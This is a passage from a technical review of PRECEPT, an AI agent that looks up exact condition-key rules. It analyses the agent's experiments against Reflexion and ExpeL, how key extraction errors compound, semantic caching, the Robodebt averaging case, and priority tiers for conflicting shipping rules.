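Shahmansoori ran all agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a temperature of 0.3 and a limit of 200 tokens per answer. The two comparison agents build on Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), and ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues. In Reflexion, the model writes down what went wrong after a failure and reads those notes on later attempts. ExpeL extracts general insights from past successes and failures. Shahmansoori strengthened both by adding a filter for condition codes and a search that matches on both keywords and meaning. He also changed ExpeL to store the solutions themselves.

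The tasks came from three simulated domains. In shipping, the agent had to choose one of four ports after a closure. In software integration, it had to choose a service after an error, and only two of the 15 options were ever correct. In travel booking, two or three of the 20 options were correct. The error messages contained no hint of the answer, so an agent could find it only by trying options and remembering what worked.

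In Experiment 1, each key contained five conditions, and training covered each key about three times. The agents then faced a mix of familiar keys and harder cases with no exact match, and they could retry up to four times. Shahmansoori repeated the experiment with ten seeds per domain. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved on the first attempt.

| Domain | Keys | Options | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
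|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software integration | 6 | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Travel booking | 17 | 20 | 94.1% | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| Shipping | 4 | 4 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 90.0% |
| Average | | | 89.7% | 48.6% | 74.4% |

PRECEPT's lead over Reflexion was statistically significant in all three domains, but its lead over ExpeL was significant only in software integration. In the other two domains, the lead over ExpeL was four to five percentage points, with a *p*-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons, so there is no evidence that the agents differed there. The shipping results are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests one test per key and seed, or 40 tests per agent, in which case a five-point lead would be a difference of two orders.

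Retries reduced the gaps. PRECEPT eventually solved 94.2% of tasks on average, ExpeL 81.0% and Reflexion 72.1%. In booking, all three solved more than 94%. PRECEPT still needed fewer steps than Reflexion, 2.32 per task compared with 5.89. This difference would matter to a shipping company even if both agents eventually found the right port, because every failed booking takes time and may cost money.

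About 80% of PRECEPT's average lead over ExpeL comes from software integration, where the two correct answers were "salesforce-backup" and "hubspot-v2" and the plain brand names were wrong. According to the logs, Reflexion chose "salesforce" on all five attempts at tasks that required "salesforce-backup". ExpeL's reasoning included the correct variant, but its answer was the brand name. In one run that Shahmansoori describes in detail, three of six tasks failed because the model did not follow correct notes or stopped following them after a few attempts.

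In these cases the model had the right information and did not act on it. That is a good reason to let a program carry out the stored action, but it has little to do with partial matches or the number of conditions. A simpler change, blocking options that have already failed, might also have helped Reflexion. PRECEPT has such a block, so it cannot choose the same wrong service five times. Reflexion evidently had none, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap would have remained with one.

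Experiment 3 varied how many times the agents saw each key in training, from one to five, and then tested them only on familiar keys, again with five conditions and ten seeds. Each cell gives the first-try success of PRECEPT, Reflexion and ExpeL, in that order.

| Training encounters per key | Software integration | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% / 35.0% / 41.7% | 77.5% / 67.5% / 77.5% |
| 2 | 98.3% / 45.0% / 36.7% | 92.5% / 75.0% / 72.5% |
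| 3 | 100% / 38.3% / 48.3% | 92.5% / 60.0% / 72.5% |
| 4 | 100% / 43.3% / 46.7% | 92.5% / 55.0% / 60.0% |
| 5 | 98.3% / 46.7% / 48.3% | 87.5% / 72.5% / 77.5% |

After one encounter per key, none of PRECEPT's leads was significant, and in shipping it tied with ExpeL, as one would expect while its table was still incomplete. From the second encounter on, PRECEPT solved nearly all integration tasks, compared with 80.0% in Experiment 1. This suggests that most of its failures in Experiment 1 involved orders that had no exact match and had to be handled by a fallback.

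Shahmansoori argues that extra training can harm verbal memory because notes about similar cases accumulate and mislead the model. Reflexion's shipping results fell from 75.0% to 55.0%, but then rose to 72.5%. With 40 tests per result, the standard error is seven to eight percentage points, so part of this movement could be chance. The results show more clearly that extra training did not help much.

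Experiment 5 tested whether the agents kept what they had learned. After three encounters per key, Shahmansoori restarted them with a different seed but the same correct answers, and presented every key four more times. He used nine seeds for software integration and ten for shipping. In integration, PRECEPT was right on the first attempt in every case. By the fourth encounter, Reflexion had risen from 31.9% to 44.8% and ExpeL from 33.3% to 46.7%.

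A program that saves a table and reads it back should lose nothing, so the 100% mainly confirms that the software worked. In shipping, PRECEPT started at 88.5%, compared with 58.0% for Reflexion and 68.5% for ExpeL. Several training processes had been saving rules at the same time, and some of those rules were wrong, but the lookup retrieved them as reliably as the correct ones. By the fourth encounter, the agent had replaced the wrong rules and reached 100%, while ExpeL had reached 92.5%.

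### How well the theory fits the results

With the illustrative values, the theorem's predicted effectiveness for verbal memory at five conditions is 0.50 × 0.75⁴ = 16%. In Experiment 1, Reflexion solved between 36.7% and 57.5% of tasks on the first attempt, and ExpeL solved between 43.3% and 90.0%.

Effectiveness is only one part of first-try success. Shahmansoori gives the full formula as

*P*₁ = *w* + (1 − *w*) · *C* · *L* · α,

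where *w* is the share of tasks that any agent can solve without training, *C* is the share of keys that appeared in training, and *L* is the probability that the agent found the right answer during training. *C* and *L* cannot exceed 1, so they can only lower the prediction. Easy tasks could raise it. To explain Reflexion's average of 48.6%, at least 39% of the tasks would have to be easy, and for ExpeL's 74.4% it would be 70%. Both agents faced the same benchmark, which Shahmansoori designed so that nobody could deduce the answers. The share of easy tasks should therefore be close to zero, and he does not report it.

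The formula leaves out lucky guesses, but including them does not make its predictions match the results. An agent that remembered 16% of the answers and guessed among four ports for the rest would succeed in 37% of shipping cases, well below both results. In software integration, an agent that had learned only which two services ever work would guess right half the time, so the same calculation gives 58%, well above both results. The assumed values are too pessimistic for shipping and too optimistic for integration, probably because the brand names caused a kind of error the theory leaves out.

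The experiments also cannot confirm that the disadvantage grows exponentially. Shahmansoori compared five conditions with one, and the test with one condition used a single seed. In that test, the baselines matched PRECEPT once they had seen each key three times. He did not test ten conditions, the number on which both the 94.4% figure and the factor of 22.6 are based.

A rough fit to the shipping data gives a much smaller advantage. Suppose verbal memory is perfect with one condition and each added condition multiplies the success rate by *p*. ExpeL succeeds in 90% of cases with five conditions, so *p*⁴ = 0.90 and *p* is about 0.974. At ten conditions ExpeL would succeed in 79% of cases, and a perfect lookup would be about 1.3 times as effective. The same calculation for Reflexion, which succeeds in 57.5% of cases with five conditions, gives a factor of 3.5. Two points are far too few to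 establish a curve, but these estimates are at least based on measured results.

### A benchmark that rewards exact memory

The benchmark's simulation runs each condition key through MD5, a function that turns any text into a number that looks random, and uses that number to select the correct answer from the valid ones. This step is separate from the hash table inside the agent. Changing a single code in the key changes the number completely, so two orders that share four of their five conditions are no more likely to have the same correct port than two orders with nothing in common.

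This makes the benchmark a clean test of memory, because a model cannot work out the answers from general knowledge. It also means that similarity between cases never helps and often misleads, so an agent that reasons from similar orders can do no better than chance on a new one. Shahmansoori acknowledges this and describes the design as a stress test. He writes that "approximate methods may perform better than on this benchmark" where conditions and answers are related in meaning.

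In real shipping, different combinations of conditions are usually related. If Ningbo refuses hazardous goods, it refuses them whether the delivery is express or standard, and whether or not the customer wants insurance. An agent that has learned this from one order can apply it to many others, but exact lookup treats each combination as a new case, even if the additional condition makes no difference. With 20 possible conditions and five in each key, there are 15,504 possible keys. Covering them all at three training encounters each would take about 46,500 training tasks. PRECEPT's largest table had 17 keys, and Shahmansoori notes that he has not tested large ones.

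The benchmark therefore favours exact lookup, which makes ExpeL's 90% in two of the three domains more impressive. Filtering notes by condition code and storing the solutions apparently brought verbal memory close to a rule store, even though similar cases offered no useful guidance. The poor results in software integration may be due more to GPT-4o-mini and misleading brand names than to verbal memory in general.

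It is also difficult to tell how much of PRECEPT's success comes from lookup, because the agent blocks failed options, deletes rules that stop working, remembers procedures and revises its own prompt. Shahmansoori names all of these as possible contributors. It would have been useful to compare PRECEPT with an agent that had only a hash table and a fallback model, and with a model that received the same table, either in its prompt or as a tool it could query. If the model with the table did as well as PRECEPT, the benefit would come from storing exact cases, and it would matter less whether a program or a model reads them.

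### What a current model could do with the same table

None of the studies discussed here gave a current model PRECEPT's table and tested it on PRECEPT's tasks, but several ran similar tests. Zahn and Chana put all stored facts into the prompt and asked for individual values. Each question specified a drug, a target and a laboratory test, much like a key with three conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model from 2025, answered every question correctly with anything from 10 to 7,000 facts in the prompt, including on a set of 1,000 facts chosen because they were easy to confuse. GPT-4o, an older model, fell to 0% accuracy at 3,000 facts.

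Even small models can look up a value in a short table. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave four open models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Every model, including the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters, was right at least 99% of the time. In one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, they found that one group of layers forms a representation of the requested word and a later layer uses it to find the matching entry. When the researchers copied this representation from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the model returned the value for the first word in 97% to 99% of cases. The keys were single words, so the test was easier than finding a key with five codes, but the list was longer than PRECEPT's tables for shipping and integration.

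These results suggest that a current model with PRECEPT's four to 17 rows in its prompt would score close to 100% on orders with a matching row, which would remove most of PRECEPT's lead in Experiments 3 and 5. The brand names might still cause errors, because none of these tests checked whether a model uses the correct entry when a wrong one is more familiar.

Strong models can also apply written rules that are more complicated than a table. In *StreamDecisionBench*, Lin and Wang (2026) had models make decisions such as whether to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. Each request contained the full rules in plain text, and a program applied the same rules to find the correct decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, agreed with the program in 1,438 of 1,440 decisions. It made both errors in the same situation, sending a product for repair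 when the rules required an inspection. Smaller and faster models agreed with the program much less often. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed in 89.9% of decisions with a little reasoning and 43.5% with none.

An error rate of 2 in 1,440 is about 14 wrong decisions in 10,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use, but a program that looks up the correct row would make none. Astra also typically took 2.35 seconds to respond, and in this simulation the situation could change before it answered. Averaged over update intervals between half a second and eight seconds, its latest decision was correct only 49.5% of the time. The delay would hardly matter for booking a ship, but it could leave a recorder running while the customer reads out the card number.

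Updates to hosted models can also affect their accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compared language models with a rule engine made by the authors' company, Aethis. The rules contained nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about a fictional spacecraft law. When the researchers repeated the seven failed questions ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong. By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.4 also improved, from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance questions. Although these changes were improvements, a company that had tested the model in March would have been using a different version from the one it tested.

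The engine and GPT-5.4 both answered all 20 especially difficult insurance cases correctly, while three other model configurations each missed the same case. The engine's perfect score is partly a matter of definition, like PRECEPT's 0%, because the correct answers followed from the same formal rules that it executes. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal tasks. The engine was significantly more accurate on these than each of three leading models, though Simpson and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5.4's largest deficits to the prompt format.

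The strongest evidence against relying on a model to apply rules given in its prompt comes from SAP. In *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct*, Klein and Hoffart (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to decide whether the data in a sales database followed the company's rules. The prompt included the database structure, the rule tables and the code that enforces them. The model accepted none of the 50 valid databases. With more reasoning, it recognised all 50 invalid ones but also reported a forbidden change of order status in every valid one. Access to a tool that ran database queries did not help. Seven checks the researchers programmed from the same rules classified every database correctly.

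GPT-5.5 failed because it had to work out what to check, and it misread details such as how the database marks a new order. A rule store is much simpler to query, because the model only has to request the row with a given key. The amount of data also matters. At 8,000 facts, the prompt in Zahn and Chana's test no longer fitted into Claude's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. After condensing 2,000 facts into a short summary, the model could answer only 40% of the questions. Hash lookup returned the right value for all 10,000 facts in their largest test, and at 7,000 facts it cost 252 times less per question than putting everything in the prompt.

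An agent could combine the two approaches by giving the model a tool that accepts a condition key and returns the matching row. The table would stay out of the prompt, so its size would not matter. The model could still send the wrong key, or receive "salesforce-backup" and answer "salesforce", as ExpeL did. The program could rule out the second error only by carrying out the action itself instead of returning the row to the model.

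## Turning a situation into a lookup key

Since exact lookup guarantees only the step from key to action, its decisions depend on how well the key describes the case.

### Choosing the conditions

In Shahmansoori's experiments, the software that generated the tasks also supplied the condition codes. One set of shipping tests used eight codes: ASIA, EURO, AMER, INTL, FAST, ECON, SAFE and BULK. The agent learned which port belonged to which codes, but it did not discover new conditions in raw text. PRECEPT can call a language model when the parser's confidence falls below 0.8, but this option was off in the reported experiments. The results therefore show how well the agent handles cases whose conditions have already been identified for it.

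A shipping company would have to draw up the vocabulary itself. If the vocabulary leaves out a condition that matters, different cases receive the same key. Suppose Hamburg accepts flammable liquids but refuses explosives. If the code HAZMAT covers both, the table can hold only one port for both, and more training will not help. A very detailed vocabulary avoids this but gives the agent many more keys to learn.

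Before looking up a rule, the program has to sort quantities into ranges, called *bins*, such as "under 100 kg" and "100 to 1,000 kg". Otherwise, an order of 50.2 kg would not match a rule for 50.3 kg. Shahmansoori names this sorting as a requirement, using 50 kg and 500 kg as his example. The edges of the bins should lie where the right action changes. If a port's crane can lift 100 kg and a bin runs from 50 to 150 kg, the stored rule will be wrong for some of the orders in that bin.

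Narrow bins make this less likely, but five quantities with ten bins each produce 100,000 keys. Narrow bins also make a measurement error more likely to put an order in the wrong bin. If weights are spread evenly over a bin of width *w* and the scale is off by *e*, the chance of this is *e*/*w*. A 1 kg error misplaces 1% of orders with 100 kg bins and 10% with 10 kg bins.

### How errors in the key add up

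Suppose a key has *N* fields and an extractor fills in each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The whole key is then correct with probability *q*ᴺ. Shahmansoori criticizes verbal memory for this same compounding, which here applies to the input of the rule store.

| Accuracy per field | 3 fields | 5 fields | 10 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 59.9% |
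| 99% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

If an extractor gets each field right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a key with ten fields will be wrong for almost one order in ten. If errors cluster in a few badly written orders, more keys will be completely right.

If a wrong key has no row in the table, the agent uses its less reliable fallback, but the log at least shows that no rule matched. If the wrong key does have a row, the agent carries out a rule meant for another case, and the log shows a successful lookup, just as it would for a correct decision. An inspector could find the mistake only by comparing the key with the original order.

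The second outcome becomes more common as the table fills up. A table of 17 rows covers about 0.1% of the 15,504 keys that 20 conditions allow, so a random wrong key would almost never match a row, whereas in a nearly complete table it almost always would. More training therefore reduces the number of misses but makes the remaining extraction errors harder to notice.

Real errors are not random, and a parser can easily miss a condition. If it misses the word "hazardous", the key for our order becomes EXPRESS+PORT-503. That combination is ordinary and probably one of the first the agent learned, and its row may well contain Ningbo. Leaving out a rare and dangerous condition tends to turn an unusual case into a common one that already has a rule.

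### Hit rate

The *hit rate*, written *h*, is the share of cases whose key matches a row in the table. If the agent decides a share *c* of these cases correctly, and the fallback gets a share *m* of the others right, the overall accuracy is

*A* = *h* · *c* + (1 − *h*) · *m*.

The following values are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on each part.

| Situation | *h* | *c* | *m* | Overall accuracy |
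|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table, reliable keys | 30% | 99% | 70% | 78.7% |
| Mature table, reliable keys | 90% | 99% | 70% | 96.1% |
| Mature table, one matching key in ten leads to a wrong action | 90% | 90% | 70% | 88.0% |

When the table is new, the fallback decides most cases, so the near-perfect lookup contributes little. This fits PRECEPT's drop in software integration from 100% on familiar keys to 80% on the mixed test. If the fallback never succeeded, the hit rate would be 80%. If it was right half the time because it guessed between the two services that ever worked, the hit rate would be 60%.

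By the same formula, a rule store makes an agent worse when *c* is lower than *m*, the share of all cases the model alone would get right. Adding the table changes the accuracy by *h* · (*c* − *m*). If the model is right 95% of the time and the table 90%, a hit rate of 90% lowers the accuracy from 95% to 90.5%. A fair comparison has to start the model and the table from the same orders, because a model that reads an order directly can also misread it.

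### Translating text into formal conditions

Most measurements of extraction accuracy come from a related task, in which language models translate rules or statements into formal logic. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the method behind Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that compares chatbots' answers with a company's policy. A model turns the policy document into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into the same variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the condition totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and the conclusion isEntryAllowed. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then checks whether the translations agree and whether the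 policy implies the conclusion.

The researchers tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, using policy rules that no person had reviewed. When all three translations had to agree, it wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions. They report this as 99.4% soundness, which counts false approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The service made only 179 approvals, of which 5.6% were wrong, and recognised 14.9% of the valid answers. With a single translation, it recognised 28.0% of them, and 7.8% of its approvals were wrong. Requiring agreement cut the number of approvals roughly in half but reduced the error rate among them by only about a quarter. An older system in the same test, LINC, failed to formalise the text in 696 decisions.

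Human review improved the generated rules in a case study of an airline's refund policy. After people spent several hours correcting them, the share of valid answers that the service recognised rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and false approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests. The reviewers had run some of the tests during the revision and kept only about a third of them back, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offered a refund for delays of at least five hours, but no translator could tell from the text whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it.

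Ambiguity can also bring back the variation that exact lookup is meant to remove. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), which combines a language model with a deterministic reasoning engine, two runs may translate the same request differently, for instance if one reuses an existing condition and the other creates a new one. In a rule store, the same order could then get different keys on different runs, and the agent would find its rule only when the key matched the stored one.

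Disagreement of this kind can serve as a warning. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents a method that looks for ambiguous requirements by checking whether different translations are logically equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to compare the two formulas. Neither method needs reference answers. Agreement is useful evidence, but a model that misreads a phrase the same way every time would still pass.

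Scores can be much higher on clean text. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports accuracies of 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets for translation into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. A company processing real orders cannot simply discard the unclear ones. For driving law, the main obstacle was that the vocabulary lacked some of the basic true-or-false conditions needed to build the formulas.

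A formally correct result can still be misleading if a condition is missing. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may mark this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

Researchers have also used models to translate whole policies into code. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, started with 88 written rules for agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had programmed 23 of them by hand. In the new system, a model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A program checks them for contradictions and invalid syntax, and a second model judges whether they match the original text.

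The generated rules blocked 85 of 86 runs in which an agent tried to change a record, although these agents were already subject to the earlier team's checks. This suggests the new rules cover more of the policy, but a faulty translation that blocked every change would have blocked all 86. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many rules were translated correctly. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) finds a similar gap in work on legislation. Most automated approaches there emphasise syntax, consistency or whether the code runs, and treat verification as a technical problem more than a legal one.

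### Exact keys and similarity search

An agent can avoid writing keys by searching for the most similar earlier case. *Semantic caches* work this way. They store a model's past answers and reuse one if the embedding of a new question is close enough to that of an old question, which saves a model call. They also provide good data on how often similarity leads to the wrong answer.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) tested different similarity thresholds on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. The table shows first the percentage of all requests answered from the cache, then the percentage of all requests that received a wrong answer from it.

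| Similarity threshold | Chatbot prompts | Search queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% / 11.4% | 85.6% / 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% / 5.16% | 28.1% / 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% / 2.68% | 10.9% / 1.37% |

A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong answers mainly because the cache answers fewer questions. For chatbot prompts, 7.1% of the reused answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.97 and 7.4% at 0.99. The true rates are probably lower, because a human check found the benchmarks' labels unreliable for very similar questions.

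Similarity thresholds fail because small differences in wording can change the answer. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are very similar but need different replies. *SemanticALLI* (2026) gives an example from business software, where requests for "DDA Revenue" and "GA4 Revenue" had a similarity of about 0.96 but referred to incompatible measures. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that, in general, adding a constraint to a question changes the required answer but barely moves the embedding. "Ship by sea" and "ship by sea, contains lithium batteries" could easily score higher than two questions that need the same answer. Any threshold low enough to match those two questions would then also match the shipping requests.

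Another model can check each match before the cache reuses the answer. In the tests by Xin and Abouelseoud, a perfect checker would have let the cache answer up to 20.6 percentage points more chatbot prompts, and up to 27.9 points more search queries, at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf checker gained at most 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts and did worse than a plain threshold on the search queries. Training it on labelled examples from each dataset raised the best gains to 6.9 points on the chatbot prompts and 2.3 points on the search queries. PRECEPT's similarity search could use a checker like this, but the company would first need to collect examples of right and wrong matches to train it on.

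Exact keys prevent such mix-ups if the key includes the distinguishing detail. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) stores agents' plans under keywords from the request and reuses a plan only if the keywords match exactly. This produced fewer false matches than similarity search and missed fewer chances to reuse a plan. Exact matching of whole sentences would rarely help. *SemanticALLI* calls exact matches "the exception, not the rule" and keeps a similarity search for everything else.

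The extractor therefore has to be accurate enough to preserve the advantage. With ten fields and 99% accuracy per field, it writes a wrong key in 9.6% of cases, not far below the 11.4% of chatbot prompts that received a wrong answer at the loosest threshold. Some wrong keys would match no row, and the agent could still recover from those.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no language model, is a well-documented case of a fixed calculation that used the wrong description of people's circumstances. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. According to Services Australia, which now runs the payments, when a person's reported income differed from the tax data and nobody could explain the difference, the agency calculated some debts by averaging the annual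 income.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13 fortnights of the year while receiving benefits. She truthfully reports no earnings while studying. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 per fortnight, so the system attributes A$500 of income to each fortnight in which she reported none. Under a simplified rule that reduces benefits by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 per fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

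The calculation was repeatable, and anyone with the figures could trace it. It gave the right result for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose writer also prepared an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, points out that students and people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. The commission's report, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, called the idea that averaging alone could prove a debt "unsound in the first place".

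Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The faulty representation produced the wrong debts, but many of them were raised because the government failed to act on complaints.

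### Inputs that are already structured

Much of the extraction problem disappears if the conditions come from a sensor or a database. A port authority's data feed can report a closure as a code, the customer can choose express delivery from a menu, and the shipping documents can carry a standard number for the hazardous substance. The program then copies these values into the key without a model having to interpret a sentence. If eight of ten fields come from reliable records and a model extracts the other two with 99% accuracy each, about 98% of the keys will be right, compared with about 90% if the model extracts all ten.

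Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how a team made this division in software that summarises industrial shift logs. In the first version, a model wrote the whole summary, and none of the outputs contained all the required sections. The developers then checked whether each field's value already existed in the input. More than half did, including times, log numbers and severity levels. A program now copies those fields and ignores anything the model writes for them, while the model handles only the fields that need judgement.

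After further fixes for shifts with nothing to report, all outputs contained the required sections. The test used only 15 synthetic logs, and a complete summary can still contain a wrong judgement. However, the copied fields matched their source in every test.

A copied value can still be wrong if a clerk ticked the wrong box or a sensor failed. It can also be accurate but unsuitable for the decision, as the annual incomes in Robodebt were. These came from a government database, and a format check would have found no errors. Somebody who knows the rule has to check that each field measures what the rule refers to, over the same period and for the same person or shipment.

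## Combining rules when several apply

A correct key is of little use if the table has no row for it, and most combinations of conditions will never get one. Each of *N* conditions can be present or absent, so there are 2ᴺ − 1 combinations with at least one condition, or 255 for eight conditions. At three training encounters per key, an agent would need 765 tasks to cover them all, but only 24 to learn one rule per condition. Shahmansoori therefore gives PRECEPT an optional way to answer new combinations with single-condition rules.

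### Priority tiers

If an order such as FAST+SAFE has no row of its own, the program splits the key and looks up the rule for each condition. If the two rules specify different ports, PRECEPT resolves the conflict with *priority tiers*, which are ranks that a programmer assigns to the conditions in advance.

| Tier | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | SAFE, SECURE, RISK, CANCEL, AUTH | Always wins |
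| Compliance | ASIA, EURO, INTL, HIPAA, AUDIT | Wins over preferences |
| Preferences | FAST, ECON, BULK, SPEED, COST | Applies if nothing higher does |

The program sorts the rules by tier and carries out the highest one. If the rule for SAFE contains Hamburg and the rule for FAST contains Ningbo, the order goes to Hamburg, and the program doesn't need a model to decide this.

The agent learns the rules but not their ranks, so more training won't fix bad decisions caused by a bad ranking. Some ranks are debatable. For example, CANCEL ranks above HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, so a cancellation rule would override a patient privacy rule. The published list also omits AMER, which the tests used, and HAZMAT. The published algorithm treats a rule without a tier as a preference, so if a shipping company added HAZMAT and forgot to rank it, rules about dangerous goods would have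 the same priority as fast delivery.

### What Theorem 3.1 promises

According to Theorem 3.1, an agent with *N* single-condition rules can construct a "resolution candidate", which may be incorrect, for up to 2ᴺ − 1 combinations. An agent that picked ports at random could also offer a candidate for every combination, so the theorem is interesting only because of the conditions under which the candidates are correct.

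The theorem requires the tiers to match the true priorities of the domain. If two or more rules share the highest tier, the program puts them into the model's prompt and asks it to work out an answer, and the theorem also requires the model to succeed. Shahmansoori calls the guarantee "conditional and path-dependent rather than universal".

The proof also assumes that the agent has learned a rule for every condition in the case, but the published algorithm checks only that it has found at least two rules. Suppose an order contains SAFE, EURO and FAST, and the agent has not yet learned the rule for SAFE. The algorithm finds the other two rules, applies the one for EURO and gives no sign that it has ignored a safety condition.

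### Eight codes and 28 pairs

Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight logistics codes, nine are ties, meaning both codes are in the same tier. SAFE is in the top tier, and the three preferences, FAST, ECON and BULK, are in the bottom one. We assume that AMER ranks in the middle with the other regional codes, ASIA, EURO and INTL. SAFE wins all seven of its pairs, and each of the four regional codes wins against each of the three preferences, so 19 pairs have a single winner. Six of the ties are between regional codes and three are between preferences. If AMER counted as a preference instead, there would still be nine ties, though some of the pairs would differ.

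Ties become more common with more codes unless SAFE is among them.

| Codes in the order | Combinations with a single winner | The same, leaving out orders with SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 of 28 (68%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| 3 | 33 of 56 (59%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| 4 | 39 of 70 (56%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
| 5 | 35 of 56 (63%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |

A shipment from Asia to Europe could easily carry both regional codes, so ties may be routine for the company. The model decides these cases, and two runs on the same order can again end differently. Shahmansoori argues that the results remain reproducible because the program takes the first rule it saw if the model fails to combine them. But the program does this only after the model has failed, so the answers the model does produce can still vary.

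The company could avoid ties by giving every code its own rank. It would then have to decide whether ASIA outranks EURO, and there is no reason to expect one answer to suit every order.

### When both rules have to be met

Applying only the highest-priority rule works if the agent can set aside the lower-priority one. For example, a customer who wants fast delivery can usually wait if the fast route is unsafe. But an agent often has to follow both safety and compliance rules at once.

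Suppose only Hamburg and Rotterdam are licensed for a certain hazardous substance, and only Rotterdam and Antwerp have the inspection post that European rules require for it. Only Rotterdam meets both requirements, but during training the agent happened to find Hamburg for SAFE and Antwerp for EURO, and stored those. For an order with both codes, PRECEPT applies the higher-priority rule and books Hamburg, which lacks the required inspection post. Passing both stored rules to the model might not help either, because neither mentions Rotterdam.

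The agent lost the necessary information when it stored one successful port for each condition instead of all the permitted ones. With complete sets, a program could find the answer by intersection:

{Hamburg, Rotterdam} ∩ {Rotterdam, Antwerp} = {Rotterdam}.

The agent could then choose among the remaining ports by preferences such as speed or cost. If none remained, it could pass the order to a person instead of dropping the compliance rule. The drawback is that the agent would have to learn which ports each condition allows, and one successful booking reveals only one of them.

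### Experiment 2

In Experiment 2, Shahmansoori trained the agents on cases with one condition, showing each of eight conditions three times. He then tested them on cases with two or three conditions, using ten cases per test and repeating each test with ten seeds. The table gives first-try success with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | PRECEPT | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping, two conditions | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 57.3% ± 11.6 | 47.7% ± 14.6 |
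| Shipping, three conditions | 78.0% ± 9.4 | 43.0% ± 13.9 | 40.0% ± 10.1 |
| Software integration, two conditions | 41.7% ± 33.4 | 18.1% ± 16.4 | 11.2% ± 11.2 |
| Software integration, three conditions | 49.0% ± 25.7 | 17.0% ± 11.5 | 25.0% ± 21.6 |

PRECEPT's lead over Reflexion was statistically significant in all four tests. In shipping, retries almost eliminated the gap, and every agent eventually solved at least 93% of cases. In integration, PRECEPT eventually solved 53.3% of cases with two conditions and 58.3% with three, compared with 32.4% to 42.4% for the other agents.

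The perfect score in shipping is impressive, but the test's design must have suited the method. In the earlier experiments, the correct port depended on a hash of the whole key, so a single-condition rule would have been right only about a quarter of the time. PRECEPT could reach 100% only in a simulation where the answer for a pair follows from the single conditions. The test therefore shows that tiers work when the priorities fit them, but not how often real priorities fit them. The interval of ± 0.0 only means that all ten seeds had the same score. An agent that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 100 independent cases right.

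It is also unclear how GPT-4o-mini handled the ties. If the test drew pairs evenly, about a third of them were ties, and the model resolved all of these correctly. If the model had picked at random between tied rules that name different ports, we would expect 84% on pairs and 78% on triples. The triples figure matches the measured result, but the pairs figure is far too low, so random choice does not explain both results. The pairs in the test may have included few ties.

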